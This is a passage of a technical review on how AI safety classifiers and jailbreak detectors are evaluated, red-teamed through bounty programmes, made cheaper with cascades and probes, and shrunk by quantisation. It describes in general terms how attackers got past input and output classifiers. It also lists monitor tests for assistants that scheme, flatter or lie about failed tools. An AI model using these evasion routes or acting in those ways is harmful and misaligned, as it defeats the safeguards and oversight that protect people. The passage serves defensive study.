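Comparing text easily finds exact copies, and similarity scores catch many near-copies. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, removed duplicates from every part of its data, along with any overlap between the prompts used to set thresholds and those used for testing. It also found that the prompts in one public attack collection all made the same underlying request and differed mainly in the text added to it, which this kind of filtering can miss. The study rebuilt the collection around 850 different requests.

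Prompts written after a classifier's release can't have been in its training data, but the next version may be trained on them. A private test set stays unseen for longer, although outsiders can't check its labels. Researchers who train their own classifier can instead withhold an entire data source or attack type from training.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, withheld one source at a time. The data were about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, some containing attacks and some ordinary text, and the classifiers were linear probes on a language model's activations. For each dataset D_i, Fomin trained a probe on all the others and tested it on D_i:

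score_i = performance on D_i of a classifier trained on every dataset except D_i

Llama 3.1 8B had an area under the ROC curve of 0.996 when all the datasets were mixed before being split into training and test data, which is the usual method. The area was 0.912 when whole datasets were withheld from training. Across the four language models tested, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

This can happen without any test prompt leaking into the training data. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so a probe that recognises the format of a harmless email dataset can label all its emails harmless without learning anything about attacks. A separate probe on the same kind of activations identified a prompt's source dataset 89.1% of the time. Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts explain the whole gap, since removing 14 of them barely changed the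 result. Seven standard remedies changed performance on withheld datasets by −1.75 to +0.7 points.

Withholding a type of attack from training is a weaker test if the remaining types resemble it. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector caught 99.98% of attacks of types absent from its training, with no false alarms. But all four types try to extract the operator's hidden instructions. The harmless prompts in training and testing also came from one pool, so the detector could avoid false alarms just by recognising prompts from that pool.

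### Public prompts against newly written ones

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (November 2025), Richard Young tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. About half of the new prompts present a harmful aim as academic research or corporate work.

The table shows accuracy for the nine guards with separate published scores. Recall is calculated from Young's figures, assuming that each guard judged all ten harmless new prompts correctly. This assumption gives the largest possible fall in recall.

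| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Fall in points | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91% | 29% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 85% | 37% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B (NVIDIA) | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 49% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 49% | 22% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 83% | 43% |
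| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 34% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 22% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 59% | 47% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 51% | 46% |

Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the smaller share of harmless prompts in the new set. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard that rarely flags anything is much more accurate on the public set. This difference accounts for nearly all of the 26-point fall in accuracy for the larger Llama Guard 3, which caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set.

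The ten harmless prompts can't explain Qwen3Guard's drop in recall, which was at least 50 points however it classified them. Young suspects that the model's training data included public benchmarks, but accepts that the experiment can't prove this. The new prompts may simply be harder, since Young wrote them in styles that seemed likely to succeed.

Some of the new prompts are also arguably harmless. One published "boundary case" is "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?", and another new prompt asks for a late refund because of a death in the family. For most boundary cases, the study counted a guard as wrong if it let the prompt through. The labellers agreed closely with each other, but they may have applied a stricter policy than the one the guards learned. A fairer test of contamination would match each public prompt with a new one that asks for the same thing in the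 same style.

Young also interprets Qwen3Guard's results in two incompatible ways. The model's accuracy varied by only one point across seven instruction formats, which Young takes as evidence that it understands harm. But Young takes its lower accuracy on new prompts as evidence that it overfitted to benchmarks. The stable accuracy across formats isn't evidence for or against either claim, since the test prompts stayed the same.

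The guards with the smallest falls are not the best choice for unfamiliar attacks, although Young suggests they may be. Granite Guardian 3.2 and the smaller Llama Guard 3 each got more than a third of the harmless prompts wrong. Granite Guardian 3.2 also replied to the prompt as a chatbot would, instead of classifying it, in about 11% of cases, and Nemotron did so in about 14%. In those cases, a product that uses only the verdict would have nothing to act on.

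### A perfect score and a zero

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, June 2026) reported an even larger collapse. The team overlaps with the one that developed the recipe for ordinary processors described above. GuardNet combines three small recurrent networks, with about 47 million parameters in total, to detect jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that the main model then follows.

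The team compared it with protectai-v2, a detector with 184 million parameters. Protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the team, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues call this evidence of memorisation and a complete failure to generalise to newer attacks.

The two sets test different abilities, however. The first contains prompt injections and jailbreaks. The second contains plain requests, with no disguise or attempt to override instructions. Half of them are harmful, such as a request for a phishing email. Protectai-v2 is a prompt injection detector, so it would not be expected to flag openly harmful requests. Fomin likewise found that it flagged 0% of plain harmful requests in other data.

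Nor is the zero comparable with the other scores in the ranking. Neves and colleagues say that they took each model's best F1 over all thresholds. But half of the 200 prompts are harmful, so a threshold low enough to flag everything gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of

2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667

No model's best F1 on this set can be lower than that, so the zero must come from a fixed threshold. GuardNet's 0.714 uses the best threshold for these prompts, where it flags 53% of the harmless ones. The area under the ROC curve is a fairer comparison because it needs no threshold. It was 0.747 for GuardNet, 0.600 for protectai-v2, and 0.864 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 used as a judge.

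Attacks that protectai-v2 should recognise give better evidence that it generalises poorly. Fomin found that it caught only 8% of injections hidden in emails, documents and other outside data. A rival detector from Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless text.

This kind of mismatch also helps explain Llama Guard's weak results in Young's study, where about 700 of the 800 harmful public prompts came from jailbreak collections. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard flagged 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, many of which try to change how the main model behaves without naming a specific harm.

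### A new kind of text: other models' reasoning

Many products show users the main model's reasoning trace, which can contain dangerous details even when the final answer is harmless. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningShield*, had experts label 800 answers and 800 traces from four commercial models. All six existing moderation tools they tested did worse on the traces. Llama Guard 4, for example, had an F1 of 44.7 on Grok-3's answers and 29.3 on its traces.

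Li and colleagues then built classifiers for traces. They trained the same base models as GuardReasoner, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, in the same two stages. The 7,000 training traces came from four open models. Three other language models labelled these traces by majority vote, and people settled the cases where all three disagreed. Experts labelled the test traces by hand.

The smallest GuardReasoner averaged an F1 of 78.7 on the test traces, compared with 87.5 for the ReasoningShield model of the same size. GuardReasoner's 8-billion-parameter version, eight times larger, reached only 80.6. The classifiers also learned different definitions of harm. ReasoningShield's definition includes partial information that only hints at a harmful method, and its test labels follow that definition. The 8.8-point lead therefore reflects training on that definition as well as on traces.

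Part of the difficulty is the length of the traces. Cutting 200 traces into pieces of 100 tokens and flagging a trace if any piece looked harmful raised Llama Guard 4's F1 from 50.7 to 76.7 and WildGuard's from 63.9 to 85.3, without any new training. The larger ReasoningShield model still scored higher, at 92.5, and reads each trace only once.

The training traces came only from open models, so traces from commercial models test whether the new skill transfers. The table shows average F1. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 were not specially trained for this task but received the team's detailed instructions.

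| Model | Traces from open models | Traces from commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningShield 1B | 89.4 | 77.7 |
| ReasoningShield 3B | 91.8 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 87.8 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B with instructions | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 72.8 | 42.2 |

The smaller ReasoningShield model lost 11.7 points on traces from commercial models. The two general models, which were not trained on either kind of trace, lost 6.5 to 7.6 points, so about two thirds of the ReasoningShield model's loss is probably because the commercial traces are harder. The rest may be because they were unfamiliar. A large general model with good instructions did as well as the specialised students on the unfamiliar traces, although it needs far more memory and time.

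### Retraining after a new attack appears

Lee and colleagues' student classifier handled several well-known jailbreak methods about as well as its teacher, Llama Guard 3. Both failed on CipherChat, an attack family that disguises harmful text in a character code, with AUPRC below 0.5.

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both models for 200 steps on a CipherChat dataset of 25 harmful instructions with responses. Each step also included examples from the original training data to preserve the models' earlier performance. The student's AUPRC rose above 0.9 on CipherChat and stayed above 0.8 on the original test set. The student took half as long to train as the teacher, which still performed poorly on CipherChat.

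These results come from five runs, but the dataset is tiny. At 8 examples per batch, the models must have seen each pair dozens of times. The description doesn't give the size of the test split or mention any harmless text in the same code. The student model could therefore have learned to treat encoded text as harmful, and might flag homework on character codes. The experiment shows that a developer can quickly train a small classifier to recognise a known encoding, but not that the classifier learns to understand the encoded text.

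Retraining also has to wait until someone notices the attack. A missed attack produces no alert, so the developer depends on users' reports, outside testers or a second classifier to find it. Until then the attack keeps working, and once it is blocked, the attacker can switch to a new disguise. A few days of exposure may be tolerable for spam or insults, but even one success may be too many when the attacker wants instructions for making a weapon, so the developer has a stronger reason to cover those attacks in advance.

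### Whether broader training data covers unseen attacks

GuardNet's development offers some evidence that broad coverage in the training data helps. The first version had an F1 of 0.46 on a withheld dataset. After Neves and colleagues added more languages, attack techniques and subtle injections without changing the network, F1 rose to 0.87. When they later removed every source without a permissive licence, F1 fell by about 0.16, and longer training recovered only 0.023. However, they changed several things between versions and used small test sets. Removing restricted data had barely reduced performance in the recipe for ordinary processors, which classified requests by type of harm. Attack detection may depend more on rare examples found in only a few collections.

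The second round of generated data for *SingGuard-NSFA* barely raised its scores, but those scores were measured on queries of the same kind as the training data. A test of coverage has to leave some kinds of attack out of the training data entirely.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, May 2026) tested guards on seven kinds of failure that were missing from their training data. To build that data, the team took prompts from a public dataset, had a language model answer them with a chosen degree of harmful intent, and had another model score the harm. They fine-tuned the guards on the resulting 85,164 conversations. They also used a language model to check samples for accidental examples of these failures, and the rate was usually below 1%.

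The table shows how many harmful conversations a guard with 9 billion parameters caught with its threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe ones. The last column adds two detectors of unfamiliar text, described below.

| Kind of failure | Guard alone | Guard plus detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Assistant tries to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
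| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3% | 39.2% |

The paper reports averages of 38.8% and 45.7%, but these include failures that resemble the guard's training data, which consists of conversations in which the assistant itself behaves badly. The guard did best on those failures and caught almost nothing when the harm was in program code or in a false report about a tool.

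To see whether more varied data would help, Feng and colleagues compared two ways of using the other six kinds of failure. In one, they trained six guards, each with a single extra kind, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it:

union recall = share of conversations that at least one of the six guards flags

In the other, they trained a single guard on all six extra kinds together. If training on varied failures helps a guard generalize, the single guard should catch more than the six separate guards combined. It caught many more cases of hidden tool use and scheming but about the same number of most other failures. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single guard, because six guards that each flag 1% of safe conversations can together flag up to 6%. Variety may therefore help more than the results suggest, but a developer can't count on it to help with any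 particular attack.

*AttentionSwitch* (November 2026) reports a contrasting result for a defence that adjusts a few components inside the chat model so that it refuses attacks. The defence rejected 96.44% of attacks when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.58% when training also included two families of jailbreaks. Its refusals of harmless requests barely changed. This defence builds on what the chat model already learned about harm, whereas the guards of Feng and colleagues had to learn it from a narrow dataset. Jailbreaks also often disguise requests that a model already refuses, which makes them more familiar to it than a new kind of misconduct.

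A good score on unseen attacks applies only to the attacks tested. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that one 8-billion-parameter guard let through 3% of attempts by an automated search and 19% of attempts by an attacking language model, although the search had a median of 720 tries per target and the language model had 24. Of the 64 attempts that got past the guard, 55 succeeded only for the language model, so testing with the search alone would have greatly overestimated the guard's robustness.

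Developers can also look for unfamiliarity directly, without predicting what an attack will contain. Feng and colleagues measured how surprising each conversation was to a language model trained on safe conversations. They also measured how far the guard's activations *h* lay from those for safe training conversations, which have mean μ and covariance Σ:

distance = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

They added these measures to the guard's score, using the largest weight that did not lower recall on familiar harm. In tests with a different family of models, the best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter guard matched or beat a guard about 20 times as large used alone.

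The distance measure also raises false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs. The guard alone flagged no safe conversations translated into Swahili, but with the distance measure it flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data behind the distance measure cut that to 7.6% without lowering recall. An operator could correct such errors one at a time, but would first have to notice them, and until then nearly all harmless Swahili conversations would be blocked.

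## Human red teaming of classifiers trained on synthetic data

The tests described so far run a fixed list of prompts through a classifier once. A person who wants a harmful answer can read the refusal, change the prompt and try again. Suppose that a classifier blocks 95% of attempts and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − 0.95^n

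which passes 50% at the 14th attempt and 99% at the 90th. Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who repeats a failing idea does worse than the formula predicts, and someone who learns from each refusal does better.

A bounty programme measures this more directly. The developer invites people to attack the system, pays them for successes and logs every attempt. The logs give the success rates and times to first success.

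Anthropic's bounties pay for universal jailbreaks, which work reliably on nearly every question. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone without scientific training needs detailed help with many steps of a weapons process and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Such a person gains little from a trick that extracts one answer and much more from a universal jailbreak.

### The 2025 prototype

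Sharma and colleagues ran their programme through HackerOne, a company that organises bounties for security flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants were given ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer them. The programme paid $95,000 in total.

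A language model graded the answers in four steps:

1. A model without safeguards answered each question.
2. A language model turned those answers into a rubric, a list of the key points they had in common.
3. A grader counted how many of those points the attacker's answer contained.
4. The answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as much as the average unguarded answer.

For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. Real attackers get no such feedback.

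The team estimated the hours spent red teaming by counting the blocks of time in which each person used the system, then calibrating the total against hours that participants reported in a survey. The estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of that interval, and even that may be too high if participants overstated their hours.

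None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with half the detail of an unguarded answer, though nine answered more than six. When the team required full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports.

One report seemed to succeed on everything, but this was because a bug let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

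In the best reports, participants mostly either rephrased a forbidden question as an innocent-sounding one or drew out very long answers that collected rubric points through volume. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these attackers exploited the grading more than the classifiers, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than answers from an unguarded model. But someone who knows the real question might still learn something from the answer to the innocent version.

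Sharma and colleagues also estimate how useful partial success would be to an attacker. Based on their best participant's results, they assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process. If the steps are independent, the chance of detailed answers to all N steps is 0.6^N, or about 0.6% for ten steps. They offer this only as an illustration, and its assumption that the steps are equally difficult doesn't match their own results, in which the hardest question was jailbroken in four reports and the easiest in more than 30.

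The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which made it unusable as a product. A system that refused everything would have had a perfect record in the bounty programme, so the result shows that strong resistance is possible if the system also refuses a large share of ordinary traffic.

To see what each part contributed, the team replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different configurations. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safeguards and 14% against one with ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The 16% rate is low probably because many participants had changed their questions so much that even a model without safeguards no longer gave the forbidden answer.

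### A usable version and an automated test

Sharma and colleagues then built cheaper classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the chemical-weapons constitution described earlier. They ran 5,681 automated attacks on the new system, using attack types and text transformations absent from the training data.

The guarded system blocked over 95% of them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its own safety training blocked 14%. The classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%. The team measured the 0.38-point rise in refusals on 5,000 real conversations.

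No single transformation got answers to all ten test questions, which suggests some protection against universal jailbreaks. But the 2025 study tested this practical version only against a fixed list of attacks, not against human attackers. The system that did withstand human attackers refused far too much.

Using the newer method with the original, broader constitution, the team got a refusal rate of about 1.74% on real traffic and fewer successful attacks than with the prototype. However, the attacks came from participants who had been targeting the prototype, so they may have been poorly suited to the new system.

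### Judging an answer together with its prompt

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues put a practical version of the same design, with separate input and output classifiers, through a bounty programme. Participants had eight questions, and a method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five at half the unguarded detail. The main measure is

vulnerability rate = 1,000 × high-risk vulnerabilities / attempts

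Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. Four of the methods elicited answers to all eight questions, and the participants who found those four reported working for an average of 27 hours.

The successful attacks fell into two broad types. Some spread a request across harmless-looking text so that the input classifier missed it. Others had the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which did not receive the prompt, could not recognise it.

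Both types of attack can make the main model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by testing two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The difference worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

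The exchange classifier addresses both types. It checks the prompt alone, then rechecks it with the partial answer every few tokens as the main model writes. It needed no new training because the existing input classifier worked well when given the whole exchange. Participants found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts. Only one of them produced answers to all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find. The classifier requires 50% extra computation because a larger model now reads the answers as well as the prompts.

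### A cheap first stage

Most traffic is plainly harmless, so running a large classifier on all of it wastes computation. In a cascade, a small classifier reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two classifiers per exchange and e is the share passed on, then

average cost = c₁ + e · c₂

In Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of traffic reached the second. If the second classifier's compute, c₂, is set to 1, the cascade's average compute is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier.

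The first stage can afford many false alarms, since a false alarm there means a second check instead of a refusal. It can't afford many misses, because the larger classifier never sees what the first one lets through:

recall of the cascade ≤ recall of the first stage

The team therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its internal tests. Participants then found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, nearly the same rate as for the exchange classifier.

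### Training a probe to watch an answer as it grows

By the formula, a first stage that used almost no computation would remove three quarters of the remaining computation. A linear probe, as described earlier, adds almost none.

A probe has to give a score at every token, but the training label applies to the whole exchange. In the invented bookshop example from earlier, the assistant must not reveal endings. An answer might describe the summer party in *The Glass Orchard* for two sentences and name the thief in the third. The whole exchange is labelled "forbidden", although the first two sentences are harmless. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring those sentences as harmless, and would push it towards 0.5 on any opening that harmless and harmful answers share.

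Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They first smoothed the probe's logits z_t by averaging each one with those before it, over a window of M = 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (1/M) · (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1))

One odd token can then no longer flag an exchange. They also weighted each token's loss by how harmful the probe currently thinks the text is:

loss = Σ_t w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

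Here y is the label of the whole exchange, and τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Suppose the smoothed logits for the three sentences about the party and the thief are −4, −4 and 3. The table compares the weighted loss with a plain average over the three sentences.

| Label of the exchange | Plain average | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden (the third sentence names the thief) | 2.70 | 0.06 |
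| Permitted (the third sentence is harmless) | 1.03 | 3.04 |

The probe is correct if the exchange is forbidden, and only the weighted loss reflects that. If the exchange is permitted, the high score on the third sentence is a false alarm that would cut off the answer, and the weighted loss penalizes it about three times as heavily.

The team tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose prompts were not in the training data. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. A probe with both changes let through fewer attacks than a probe with only one, and a probe with neither let through the most. Reading all the main model's layers also helped, and the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It beat the cascade's small first-stage classifier and nearly matched the larger one, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more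 harmless scientific requests.

These figures may overstate how well all the classifiers work. An attack counted as blocked if the classifier flagged the answer at any point, even near the end, when a user reading the answer as it was generated would already have seen most of it.

### Combining the probe with a classifier

A probe and a separate classifier make different mistakes. On the same attack data, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. A separate classifier takes only the text as input, while the probe uses the main model's internal activations. Averaging the logits of a probe and a classifier let through fewer attacks than using either alone or averaging two separate classifiers, which takes more compute. The team chose the averaging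 weights on the test data, but equal weights did almost as well, so this probably made little difference.

The production system uses the combination as its second stage. The probe scores every exchange, and if its score is high enough, the Haiku classifier also reads the exchange. The final score is

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the classifier gives an attacker's disguised text a logit of −1, which alone would mean a 27% probability of harm. If the probe gives it a logit of 3, the final logit is 1.2, a probability of 77%. The attacker has to find a disguise that lowers both scores.

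Since the probe sends about 5.5% of real traffic to the classifier, average compute is about 0.055 on the scale used above, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's. Out of every million exchanges, about 55,000 would reach the classifier and 500 would end in a refusal.

### The four systems compared

The table collects the results, with compute shown relative to that of the older pair of classifiers. The 95% ranges are calculated from the published counts, on the assumption that vulnerabilities are found independently.

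| System | Computing cost | Refused traffic | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand attempts (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 (0.010–0.032) |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 (0.001–0.032) |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 (0.003–0.021) |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 (0.0001–0.028) |

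The large reduction in compute is well supported. If the older classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model, as in the 2025 study, the production system would add less than 1%. This is a rough estimate because the two studies used different models.

The fall in the vulnerability rate is much less certain. Cunningham and colleagues call the production system the most robust of the four, and it has the best result in the table, with one vulnerability found in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. But if it had been as weak as the oldest system, attackers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence favours an improvement but doesn't establish its size.

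The four programmes also tested systems protecting three versions of Claude. Before testing the cascade, the team replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward from $25,000 to $35,000, paid more for universal methods and less for narrower ones, and gave participants sample questions with their rubrics. Most of these changes should have helped attackers, which makes the later results somewhat more impressive. Paying less for narrower methods could have had the opposite effect, since a method that answers six of the eight questions counts as a high-risk vulnerability but earns less.

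The final system built by Cunningham and colleagues had a refusal rate of 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% for their own version of the older design. They contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 study, which suggests a sevenfold improvement, but that comparison is not like-for-like. Two of the other systems refused less than the final one.

### Attackers outside the programme

No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert attackers outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme therefore measures what its participants can do in the time the reward justifies. The study reports no comparable outside result for the production system.

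Government testers had similar success earlier. Anthropic worked with the American and British government institutes that test AI models, and reports that they got past its early classifiers with prompt injection and developed a universal jailbreak. The company says it fixed the injection weaknesses and made wider changes to its safeguards in response to the jailbreak.

These outside findings matter because Anthropic designed the classifiers, chose the questions, set the rewards and graded the answers in both bounty programmes. In the 2025 programme, participants also earned nothing extra for detail beyond half the level of an unguarded model's answer, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks. The later programme added a bonus for answers that reached 75% of that level.

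Both bounty programmes also covered only weapons, which ordinary users seldom ask about. That makes a refusal rate of 0.05% easier to reach than it would be for harassment or medical advice.

The results also don't carry over to the small students described in earlier sections. Even the cascade's first stage was a language model about a third the size of a Haiku model. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, robustness rose consistently with size, so an encoder with 66 million parameters would probably be less robust. The probe is far smaller than any of them, but it works only alongside the model whose activations it reads. A phone that ran its own language model could run a probe on it with little extra compute, but it would still lack the larger classifier that checks what the probe flags. None of the bounty programmes covered here tested a probe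 alone.

### Deployed filters in late 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was also running classifiers against cyberattacks, where harmful and harmless requests are much harder to tell apart because a security professional testing a client's network asks for the same things as an attacker. Anthropic's post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 sorts requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The classifiers are meant to block the first two groups. They also block a large share of the low-risk group and some benign requests, because Anthropic sets the threshold so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls this a safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

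The same post proposes a 0 to 4 scale for jailbreak severity, based on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The scale therefore treats breadth as a matter of degree, whereas the bounty programmes set a threshold of six of eight questions. Anthropic also invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5's cyber safeguards through HackerOne.

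Cunningham and colleagues warn that software bugs can defeat a classifier as effectively as a jailbreak. The 128 stray tokens in the 2025 programme were a small example. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a far larger failure, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated and talked to the company's models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

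Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people sent during that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, nearly all from the company's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This result is reassuring but incomplete, because a check of users' messages could miss a disguised request for the same reasons that input classifiers do.

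Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists the classifiers as one layer of defence alongside offline monitoring, access controls, a bounty programme and rapid response to new attacks. It assesses publicly known universal jailbreaks as a separate threat.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. Its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Anthropic also announced a separate six-week delay to the training of its next model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that this delay was not a response to any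 particular risk.

Amodei's statement covers misuse classifiers in general, so it doesn't show that the weapons classifiers in the production system had become weaker. A classifier that is good enough for one model can be inadequate for a stronger one, because the stronger model may help an attacker more with half the detail of its best answer than the weaker model does with a complete answer. If a disguise lowers a model's accuracy by a third, the loss also hinders an attacker less when the model was more accurate than the attacker needed.

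## How pruning and quantisation shrink a safety classifier

The classifiers in the bounty programmes ran in data centres, but a classifier on a phone has to fit into much less memory. A model's size is roughly

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

A classifier with 1.5 billion weights stored as 16-bit numbers takes up about 3 billion bytes. Pruning reduces the number of weights, and quantisation reduces the number of bits per weight.

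### Rounding one weight

A 4-bit number can take 16 values, usually the whole numbers from −8 to 7. To store a weight w, the software divides it by a step s, rounds the result and keeps the whole number. It multiplies by s again when the model runs:

Q(w) = s × clip(round(w / s), −8, 7)

The clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest endpoint. If the step is 1/7, a weight of 0.30 equals 2.1 steps, so the software stores it as 2 and the model calculates with 2/7, or about 0.286.

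An 8-bit number can take 256 values, so quantisation can use steps of 1/127 and still cover weights between −1 and 1. A weight of 0.3 is 38.1 steps, which rounds to 38 and is restored as 38/127, or 0.299. The largest possible rounding error is half a step, which is 0.004 at 8 bits and 0.071 at 4 bits. Going from 8 bits to 4 halves the file and makes the largest possible error about 18 times larger.

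The quantisation step has to be large enough for the largest weight that uses it. If one weight in a group were 10, the step would have to be 10/7, and 0.30 would round to 0. Developers therefore give each small group of weights its own step. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, tested this on a 421-million-parameter encoder that picks one of several named options. At 4 bits, using a single step for each weight matrix changed 76% of its decisions, compared with 5.5% when every 32 weights had their own step. Storing a 16-bit step for each group adds half a bit per weight in groups of 32 and a sixteenth of a bit in groups of 256.

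### Rounding after training or during it

Post-training quantisation rounds the weights of a finished model. The developer needs at most a small set of unlabelled texts to choose good steps.

Quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding while the model is still learning. The training software keeps an unrounded copy of each weight, calculates the verdict and the loss with the rounded version, and then updates the unrounded copy. Rounding gets in the way of that update, because a tiny change to 0.30 still gives 2/7 and so appears to have no effect on the loss. The usual fix, the straight-through estimator, treats rounding as if it had a slope of 1 inside the range:

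∂Q/∂w ≈ 1 if −8 ≤ w/s ≤ 7, and 0 otherwise

If a larger weight would improve the verdicts, training pushes the unrounded copy up from 0.30. Once it passes 0.357, it rounds to 3/7 instead of 2/7. Meanwhile, other weights adapt to the rounded values around them. *PD-Quant* (2022) reports that this takes labelled data and much more computation but preserves accuracy better at low bit widths.

### How rounding changes a verdict

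Suppose the weight of 0.30 is in an encoder's final layer and multiplies an activation of 4.2. It adds 1.26 to the score before rounding and 1.20 after, so the score falls by 0.06. If the score is 0.04 before rounding, the sigmoid function turns it into a probability of 0.51, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the text. After rounding, the score is −0.02 and the probability is 0.495, so the text passes.

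In a real classifier, millions of weights have rounding errors. Some errors raise the score and others lower it, and the net shift differs from text to text. The table shows four invented harmful texts.

| Text | Score before | Probability | Shift | Score after | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 0.953 | −0.06 | 2.94 | 0.950 | Blocked both times |
| B | 0.04 | 0.510 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.495 | Blocked, then passed |
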